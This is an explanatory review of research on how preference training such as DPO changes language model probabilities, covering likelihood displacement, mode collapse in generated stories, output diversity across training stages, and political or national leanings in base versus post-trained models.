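The change in the top row may be harmless, even though it looks the most dramatic. The token's probability collapsed, but the tokens that gained were "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, so the model may have been about as likely to agree as before. In the bottom row, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes", which changes the claim itself.

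Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model represents tokens. The model has a list of numbers for the context (the hidden embedding) and one for each token, and it computes a token's logit by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the products. Training on a preference pair moves the context's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two tokens' lists have in common cancels out.

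Suppose each token's list has two entries, the first of which represents negation. In this invented example, the lists are (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 3) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2), because the negation entries cancel. An update that adds half of this difference to the context raises the logit of "No" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. If the probabilities were 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes" before the update, they are 53%, 0.4% and 46% after it.

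For longer answers, the hidden embeddings along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the sums of these embeddings over each answer:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k} h^-_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred and rejected answers. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. When the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs, sets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the preferred answers. The sets with the lowest scores made the preferred answers more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

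### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two answers, and a second model classified each as a refusal or not. The researchers always marked a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one.

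After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't trained on. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the training data contained only unsafe prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. The model represented them similarly, so lowering the probability of one also lowered the probability of the other, and compliant answers became more likely. Pairs in which both answers complied had the same effect when the researchers trained on them separately. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. So a developer could count the labels in such a dataset, find that refusals were preferred whenever they were paired with compliant answers, and wrongly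 predict that training would make refusals more common. Razin and colleagues don't suggest this always happens. Developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction-following, where many different answers are acceptable and displacement may often be benign.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland attribute the drop to the downward push on the rejected answer. Reversing the SFT update for a rejected token with probability $p$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1-p)$ and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and the update is largest when the rejected token is already improbable.

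Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the probability of C with a step size of 1. A rises to 95.6%, while B falls to 4.2% and C to 0.2%. C had only one percentage point to lose, so most of A's gain comes from B, even though B was not the rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. If A was the most common answer in pretraining, rejecting a rare answer can make A even more likely.

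Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found results that fit this pattern in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where they trained Pythia-410M with DPO on human preference data. On average, log-probability fell by 11.9 for preferred answers and by 26.35 for rejected ones, but rose by 5.85 for the model's most likely tokens. These are totals over whole answers. For an answer of 100 tokens, a fall of 11.9 makes each token about 11% less probable on average, so the exact text becomes far less probable even though its individual tokens remain fairly likely.

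Razin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because DPO pushes the preferred answer up while pushing the rejected one down. In the example, if B is the preferred answer and C the rejected one, the combined update leaves A's logit unchanged and raises B from 9% to 21%. They prove that the preferred answer can never lose probability in the simplified model Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the hidden embeddings stay fixed. Squeezing may still affect where the probability goes, but the preferred answer's probability can fall only if the embeddings also change.

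*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the squeezing effect in more mathematical detail and showed that downward pushes grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. But it also kept the embeddings fixed, and its three-answer demonstration applied only the downward push, so it doesn't answer the objection.

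*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that GRPO and methods for making a model forget selected material push answers down in a similar way to DPO. *SPS* (2026) describes squeezing in reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of unlikely tokens moves probability to those that already dominate.

### Spillover between similar answers

Kim and colleagues studied how training on one pair affects answers outside it. After a single update on a single pair, the preferred answer became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and the probabilities of unrelated answers barely changed. An answer similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more probable, although no training example contained it. When they made one update on many pairs together, many of the preferred answers became less probable. They attribute this to the update for one pair also changing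 the probabilities of other pairs' answers.

The rise in the single-pair test doesn't contradict the single-prompt experiments of Razin and colleagues, who recorded the lowest point of a whole training run instead of the result of one step.

Many preference datasets contain pairs of similar answers, which can cause this problem. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection in which a language model chose between other models' answers. Both answers state that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that Dan is the protagonist. The two answers make the same claim, so the label concerns wording. They also calculated how the updates interact in a version of Llama 3 8B, and found that for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, lowering the rejected answer's probability would also lower the preferred answer's.

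Even without spillover between answers, DPO can lower the probability of a preferred answer. Kim and colleagues prove that, in this case, DPO raises an answer's probability only when the answer wins more comparisons than the model's current probabilities imply. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons will lose probability if the model's probabilities imply a win rate of 80%.

After preference training, a claim's probability may follow neither its frequency in the pretraining text nor its label in the preference data. In the OLMo-1B experiment, "Yes" became more likely although its pretraining frequency was unchanged and the training pair didn't contain it. Finding out how preference training changed a claim's probability requires sampling answers before and after training.

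### How well do the remedies work?

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO. Mouiche and Bahi compared several on Pythia-410M, including their own Gate-DPO, which pushes a rejected answer down less once its probability is low. Ren and Sutherland's extended SFT first fine-tunes the model on both answers, so that the rejected one is less improbable when DPO begins. DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number below 1. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, and Cal-DPO ties the rewards implied by the model's probabilities to a fixed target. The table shows changes in log-probability.

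| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Standard DPO and DPO-Shift achieved the largest margins, but only by making nearly everything else less probable. These results come from one small model and depend on the settings. Yang and colleagues found that DPO-Shift largely prevented the fall in the preferred answer's probability in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the margin was smaller. Luo and colleagues adjusted each update for the curvature of the loss, which raised the probability of preferred answers in both of the real models they tracked.

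Pipano and colleagues tested a remedy called SquaredPO, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model as an answer's probability falls. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% did, although preferred answers still lost probability on average. SquaredPO also prevented the decline in summary quality that prolonged training caused with DPO, but its summaries were hardly better than the original model's. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass and 34.7% after four. For SquaredPO, the figures were 50.8% and 51.0%.

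A simpler, common remedy is to add an SFT term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable. In the refusal experiment, this stopped refusal rates from falling, but removing similar pairs raised them more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) used such a term when training Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings. The preferred answers' probabilities stayed roughly constant, and at least 96% of the margin came from lowering the rejected answers' probabilities.

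Yuan then tested the model on three tasks. Accuracy hardly changed at extracting details from filings and fell by 3.5 percentage points at writing structured commands. It fell by 30 points on a task that required one of five category labels as the reply. None of the preference pairs contained answers in that format, and most of the preferred answers were long passages of prose. Yuan didn't train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show which part of the training caused the drops in accuracy. It does show that holding the probability of the preferred answers steady doesn't protect other correct answers. Yuan also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original method after correction for the number of tests.

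## Why do post-trained models favour outputs that are rare in their training text?

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, had four models write 20,000 short stories, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words. About half contained the word "lighthouse", and about a quarter had a character named Elias. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the stories, compared with 2.7 in a collection of contemporary novels and 4.0 in the fiction among Olmo 3's pretraining documents.

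The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model. Each model received five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story", with each version sent 1,000 times. The other nine words were the names Mara and Elara and seven occupations, including keeper, baker and clockmaker. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

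Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few options where many would be acceptable. Frequency in the training text alone would not readily explain why models favour a name as rare as Elias.

### Tracing the words through Olmo 3's data

Of the four models, only Olmo has public training data. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to find the fiction in that data and counted how often each word appeared. Their main figures average all four models, but the models favour different names. Elias comes mostly from Gemini (10,752 uses per million words), Mara from GPT (10,718) and Elara from Olmo (6,626). Comparing Olmo's stories with its own training data is a fairer test. The table gives rates per million words.

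| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Olmo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

The three names are more common in the post-training fiction than in the pretraining fiction, so post-training is the more likely source. But "Elara" appears about 60 times as often in Olmo's output as in its post-training fiction, and "lighthouse" about 190 times as often.

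Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and 3,053 of them (3.9%) contained any of the 11 words. Even this overstates the number of lighthouse stories, because a story that only mentions a mayor or a baker also counts. The share rises from 3.0% of stories in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

This rise may not be the cause. The datasets draw on different sources, and the share varies between sources. It is 2.6% in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that supplies about three quarters of all the stories, but over 20% in two smaller sources. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, the labels don't train the model to favour them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so it doesn't learn to copy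 the stories in that dataset.

### Rare overall, but perhaps not after a bare request

These counts cover every kind of story, but the models received requests with no details. Suppose 200 of the 78,958 stories answer such a request, and 120 of those feature a lighthouse. Those 120 would be 0.15% of all the stories but 60% of the stories that answer such a request. A model that matched its fine-tuning examples perfectly would respond to a request with no details by writing about a lighthouse 60% of the time.

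The contents of the data make this plausible. Much of the fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and a story requested about a cartoon character is unlikely to feature Elias. But Hamilton and Mimno mention seeing similar behaviour with more complex prompts, which this explanation wouldn't cover if it applied only to bare requests. They did not count stories by type of request or sample Olmo before post-training, so their results can't show whether the explanation is right. They do show that overall word counts are a very poor guide to what the model writes.

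The training data for the other three models is unknown. Hamilton and Mimno think all four probably learned from similar preference data, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the harmless lighthouse stories. If 4% of a model's stories feature a lighthouse and training eliminates nine tenths of the others, the lighthouse share rises to 29%, even though no training favoured lighthouses. They leave the idea for future work.

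Evidence from a larger set of models suggests that the pattern does not depend on any single name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. Without countermeasures, two characters picked at random from the same set of stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, which is roughly the rate for a model that picks from 14 names with equal probability.

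The favourite names differed between models and between languages. When the researchers gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models favoured new ones, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. Training text that features Elias may explain why a model picks that name, but not why it concentrates on another name when Elias is forbidden.

### Settling on one distribution

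Random numbers allow a cleaner test than stories because the possible answers are known in advance. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave models 15 tasks, such as picking a digit, rolling a die or naming a prime number below 200. They tested OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B as base models and again after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning stage. For each task, they started the model's answer in 100 ways, from "Num:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

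The base models' choices depended heavily on the opening. When the task was to pick a digit, one opening produced mostly 7s and another favoured 1. After SFT, the model gave nearly the same distribution whatever the opening, and that distribution closely resembled one that the base model had produced after one of the 100 openings.

Samanta and colleagues call this the seed distribution. They identify it by calculating the mean squared error (MSE) between distributions, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities they give each number. The seed is the base-model distribution with the lowest average MSE from the distributions after SFT. To check that fine-tuning really drew the distributions together, they calculate a distance ratio:

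$$r_d = \frac{\max_i \text{MSE}(\text{seed}, \text{SFT}_i)}{\max_j \text{MSE}(\text{seed}, \text{base}_j)}$$

A low ratio means even the SFT distribution furthest from the seed is much closer to the seed than the furthest base distribution is. The ratio dropped sharply at SFT in both model families.

A second measure, ProbMass, tracks later changes. It takes the seed's most probable numbers until they add up to 90%, then adds up the probability that another distribution gives to those numbers. Suppose the seed's top numbers are 7, 3, 4 and 8. If a later model picks 7 in 85% of cases and 3 in 12%, its ProbMass is at least 97%, even though its distribution no longer has the seed's shape. Averaged over the tasks, and with the base model set at 1.00, ProbMass rose at each stage and ended at about 1.43 for OLMo 2 and 1.28 for Tülu 3. DPO and reinforcement learning therefore mostly raised the probability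 of numbers that were already likely after SFT.

The exception was the request for a number between 1 and 500, where ProbMass fell. The distance from the seed stayed low, but this is weak evidence because when probabilities are spread over 500 numbers, they are all small, and so are the squared differences between them. If the model chose evenly, each number would also appear only about four times on average in 2,000 answers.

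Some resemblance between the seed and the fine-tuned model is inevitable, since the researchers pick the best match out of 100 after the fact. The same applies to their finding that a seed from one model family also fits the other. They can't yet predict from the base model alone which distribution fine-tuning will produce. Their finding that differences between openings disappear is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how they chose the seed.

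If SFT does extend the probabilities of one context to many others, an output that is common in that context can become dominant even if it is not common in the training text as a whole. It is unclear whether this happens with stories. For open-ended requests, such as naming a random colour, the 100 openings did not reveal a seed, but later training still concentrated probability on the answers that were common after SFT.

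### Where variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 through each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, math, code and stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

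| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training and ended up with similar output variety, but the losses happened at different points. Think's SFT answers came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started as a copy of the SFT-trained Think model, then regained some of the lost variety when it was trained on answers from a broader mix of sources. This suggests that the range of example answers affects output variety, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

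Some of this loss of variety is desirable because it comes from removing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. In creative writing, a language model acting as judge chose the stories by Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time, but those stories were much more alike. The post-trained models often used a wider vocabulary to express more similar content, so a count of distinct words would not have shown the loss of variety.

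In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 continue poems. On their measure, the variety of its continuations fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

SFT doesn't have to reduce variety, however. Its ideal solution reproduces the frequencies in the examples, so varied examples should produce varied answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

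$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people split evenly between two answers, the collision probability is 0.5. If a model gives the same two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, its collision probability is 0.82. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives a collision ratio of 1.64. The model's answers are too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started closest to 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on very few examples could move the ratio further from 1. The fourth model's ratio rose to 2.22 on one American survey before it fell back towards 1.

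Skobelev and colleagues compared models with human programmers by measuring the similarity of whole programs instead of exact matches. Two of the four models started out more varied than the humans and two less varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. The paper's mathematical analysis explains why training on limited data can leave outputs either too uniform or too varied. Variance between training runs always raises the expected ratio, but a model's remaining bias can lower it, for example if the model started with its probability spread over too many tokens. Small models trained from scratch on an artificial language were indeed too varied when they had the least data.

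A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model favours the right answers, since a model that gives A a 90% probability has the same collision probability as one that gives B a 90% probability. Still, these results count against the idea that SFT narrows a model's output regardless of what the examples contain. The large drop in Olmo 3 Think could have happened because the model learned to copy a narrow set of examples fairly faithfully.

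### Raters prefer typical text

One pressure that preference training introduces is typicality bias, people's tendency to rate familiar, predictable text more highly. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each answer was by its probability under two base models. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair had about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating, compared with 50% if typicality made no difference.

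In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. A language model judged the pairs in one of these datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters. The pattern doesn't prove that people prefer familiar text for its familiarity, because the HelpSteer pairs were matched on correctness but not on clarity or style, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

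Zhang and colleagues represent the bias by adding a term to the reward:

$$r = u + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, which they estimated at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. Substituting this reward into the KL-penalized optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{u/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

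Training therefore raises the starting probabilities of equally useful answers to the power $\gamma$. Suppose a story could begin in nine equally good ways, one with a probability of 20% and the other eight with 10% each. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 6.7, and the first opening's probability rises to 93%. The calculation shows only the direction of the effect, because the estimates of $\alpha$ come from average log-probabilities per token, while the formula applies to whole answers.

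Typicality bias can make a model always give an answer that it previously favoured only slightly, but it can't make the less probable of two equally useful answers overtake the other. It could explain the dominance of Elias only if the reference model already favoured that name after a bare request. If an output started out less probable than its rivals, something else must explain why the model now favours it.

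### How preference training amplifies a majority

Such an advantage can come from a modest majority of raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when raters disagree. Suppose 70% prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward that corresponds to this split is

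$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The KL-penalized optimum, derived earlier for reinforcement learning, adds this difference divided by $\beta$ to the log-odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, it adds 8.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4,800. If the two answers started out equally likely, A ends up with 99.98% of the probability, even though three in ten raters preferred B.

The table shows A's optimal probability for other majorities. The last column starts with A at 1% and B at 99%.

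| Raters who prefer A | Equal start, β = 1 | Equal start, β = 0.1 | A starts at 1%, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 7% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | 99.99% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model's probabilities match the raters' split. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the ratio between the two groups of raters to the 10th power or higher. As the last column shows, the raters' preferences can then outweigh the frequencies in the training text, and an answer that is rare in the reference model can take over completely if enough raters prefer it.

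The same arithmetic applies when raters barely care about a choice. If they lean slightly towards one of two synonyms, the optimal model uses that word far more often than their preference would justify. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, and it repeatedly named the doctor Amelia. They then split the KL penalty into a term that rewards variety and a term that keeps the model close to the reference model. Giving more weight to variety produced a wider range of names and plots, but too much weight made the writing worse.

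*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also attributes mode collapse to the training objective. It argues that under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimal solution tends to concentrate probability on a narrow set of outputs. On this view, better optimization would not restore the missing variety.

Neither typicality bias nor majority amplification explains Olmo 3 Think's behaviour well. Its outputs lost most of their variety during SFT, before it was trained on any preference pairs. Its DPO pairs involved no human choices, and its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. Raters' preferences may have influenced it indirectly, through the models that wrote its examples, but no experiment has tested this. The two mechanisms are more plausible for models trained on large numbers of human comparisons, though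 nobody has reported whether raters prefer stories about lighthouses.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A model can retain information about alternative answers even when its direct answers show mode collapse. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked models to name a US state, the answers were mostly a few states such as California and Texas. When they instead asked for all possible answers with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities were close to the relative frequencies of the state names in RedPajama, a public collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

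This is suggestive, but RedPajama is only a stand-in for Claude's undisclosed training data. A model could also produce a similar list by inferring that populous states are mentioned more often, even if it retained no direct record of how often each name appeared.

Asking for several answers with probabilities also helped when the researchers ignored the stated probabilities and just counted the answers. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, 100 direct answers covered 10% of the correct ones on average, compared with 67% for the new prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also examines the gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it, tracing the gap to the logits and linking it to post-training for following instructions.

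The same gap appears with dice rolls, where word frequency is irrelevant to the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to roll a die, it nearly always gave the same number, often a 4. The numbers came up about equally often when they asked for several rolls and the probability of each.

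## Do political and national leanings come from pretraining or post-training?

Both pretraining and post-training can produce political and national leanings. Researchers who compare base models with their post-trained versions usually find clear leanings only after post-training. Researchers who study the pretraining text find leanings there, and weaker versions of them in base models. In two other experiments, researchers changed the text at one stage of training and measured the effect.

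### Choosing between countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four come from China (Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4), two from the United States (Llama 3 and Gemma 4) and one from France (Mistral).

The test used 79 short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down and kills the crew. Bladon and Bent asked the model which country acted more justifiably, and it had to answer A or B. They read the probabilities of the two tokens instead of sampling answers, then calculated the log-odds, with positive values favouring China.

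A model's answers might be biased towards the letter A, the first country named or the defending side. To cancel these effects, the researchers averaged over both orders of the countries and varied which one was the aggressor. They also reversed the question by asking which country acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should then change its answer, and the main analysis uses the 31 accounts where the answer changed in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. With a cutoff of 50%, 75 accounts qualified and the leanings were in the same directions.

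| Chinese-made model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model was close to neutral, while its post-trained version favoured China by about 18 to 1. The three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. All seven models except Yi therefore moved in the direction associated with their maker.

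Qwen's preference extended to invented countries. Of eight made-up names, it favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most (+0.88) and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least (−1.03). The training text almost certainly contained no claims about these countries, so the frequency of such claims can't explain the result, although the model may associate the names with real places.

### How strong is the evidence from seven models?

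If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least six of the seven would match their makers in 8 of the 128 possible outcomes, and at least six would go against them in another 8. The p-value is therefore 16/128, or 0.125, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05. A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives p = 0.032.

Both tests include GLM 4, whose base model behaved unlike the other six. It had much stronger preferences between countries, and post-training weakened them. Bladon and Bent suspect that this base model had already been trained on instructions. Without GLM 4, five of six models match their makers, and the first test gives p = 0.22.

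Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. For the Western models, "the direction of the maker" means against China, not necessarily in favour of the maker's own country. Post-trained Mistral, for example, disfavoured France in English, with log-odds of −1.46.

Qwen's preference also shrank when the models had to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before answering. Its log-odds fell to 0.84, and its final answers split almost evenly between China and the other country.

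The test may also miss leanings in base models. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score means little. The other base models gave the two letters at least 99%, but a model can do that without connecting the letters to the countries, and it would then look neutral. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made some existing preferences measurable instead of creating them.

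### Left and right, before and after

Tests of left–right politics show a similar pattern. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to respond to 89 political statements, using 30 combinations of wording and instructions. They scored the answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families, base models scored around zero on average and instruction-tuned models scored further left.

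A base model can have political leanings even if its scores average zero. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt began "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and far to the right when it began "Please respond to the provided statement".

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives examples of how this happens. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people. It was apparently imitating the kind of person likely to write each opening. The post-trained version described the policy or listed arguments on both sides. The average political lean over many prompts could therefore be close to zero for both versions, even though the base model takes sides and the post-trained one mostly doesn't.

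Tam also suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from making models choose between fixed answers, which rules out a balanced reply. Fixed answers can't fully explain Faulborn and colleagues' results, because they let the models answer freely in nine of their ten types of prompt and still found a left lean.

Base models often don't answer yes-or-no political questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found that "yes" and "no" were usually not even among a base model's ten most likely tokens. So they gave each model 60 answers from a questionnaire completed by a member of the Swiss parliament and asked it to predict the next one. They repeated this for up to 192 members and compared the average predicted probability of "yes" with the share of members who actually answered "yes".

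For four of the seven questions, instruction tuning changed this difference by less than 10 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. The largest change was on whether it is best for a child if one parent stays home full-time. The base model overestimated agreement by 21 points, while the instruction-tuned model underestimated it by 26.5. Across the questions, the Llama models had no consistent liberal or conservative bias. This method makes base and post-trained models easier to compare, but it measures how well the models predict other people's opinions, and those predictions may differ from what a model says when a user asks for its view.

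### Changing only the post-training data

Comparing a base model with its finished version can't show which part of post-training caused a change. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models separately on real chatbot conversations from WildChat and on machine-written instructions and answers from Alpaca. They then asked the models questions about topics such as immigration and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

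Fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca left neutral answers about as common as before but raised supportive ones by 15 points. Both versions had the same pretraining, so only the fine-tuning data can explain the difference between them.

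Preference training on a standard dataset, UltraFeedback, usually had smaller effects, because the preferred and rejected answers took very similar stances and so provided little signal for favouring one over another. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that differed in stance, preference training could change the model's position. The effect also depended on the method. Even with UltraFeedback, a variant of DPO called SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, compared with 1 point for DPO.

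### Political stances in the training text

The main evidence for pretraining comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to label between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. On average, 5.4% of pretraining documents had a political leaning, compared with 2.5% of post-training documents.

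They then compared the stances in the text with those of the models on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. For the text, the stance on each issue was

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $O$ is the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.5. For the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions that they ran 30 times. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores were correlated.

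| Dataset | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's stances (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 1.66 | 0.91 (0.59 to 0.98) |
| Olmo 3 SFT | 6.28 | 0.96 (0.80 to 0.99) |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 4.46 | 0.93 (0.67 to 0.99) |
| Falcon 2 pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 (0.46 to 0.98) |
| Pythia pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 (−0.09 to 0.93) |

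The average correlation was 0.88, and every model's correlation was statistically significant except Pythia's. Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, though its stances were weaker. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining had already established the match between text and model.

### What can eight policy issues show?

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equally strong. Suppose the text scores +0.4, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.4 on four issues. If a base model's scores are a quarter of the text's and a post-trained model's are double the text's, both models have a correlation of 1 with the text. Post-training could make every stance eight times as strong without changing the correlation.

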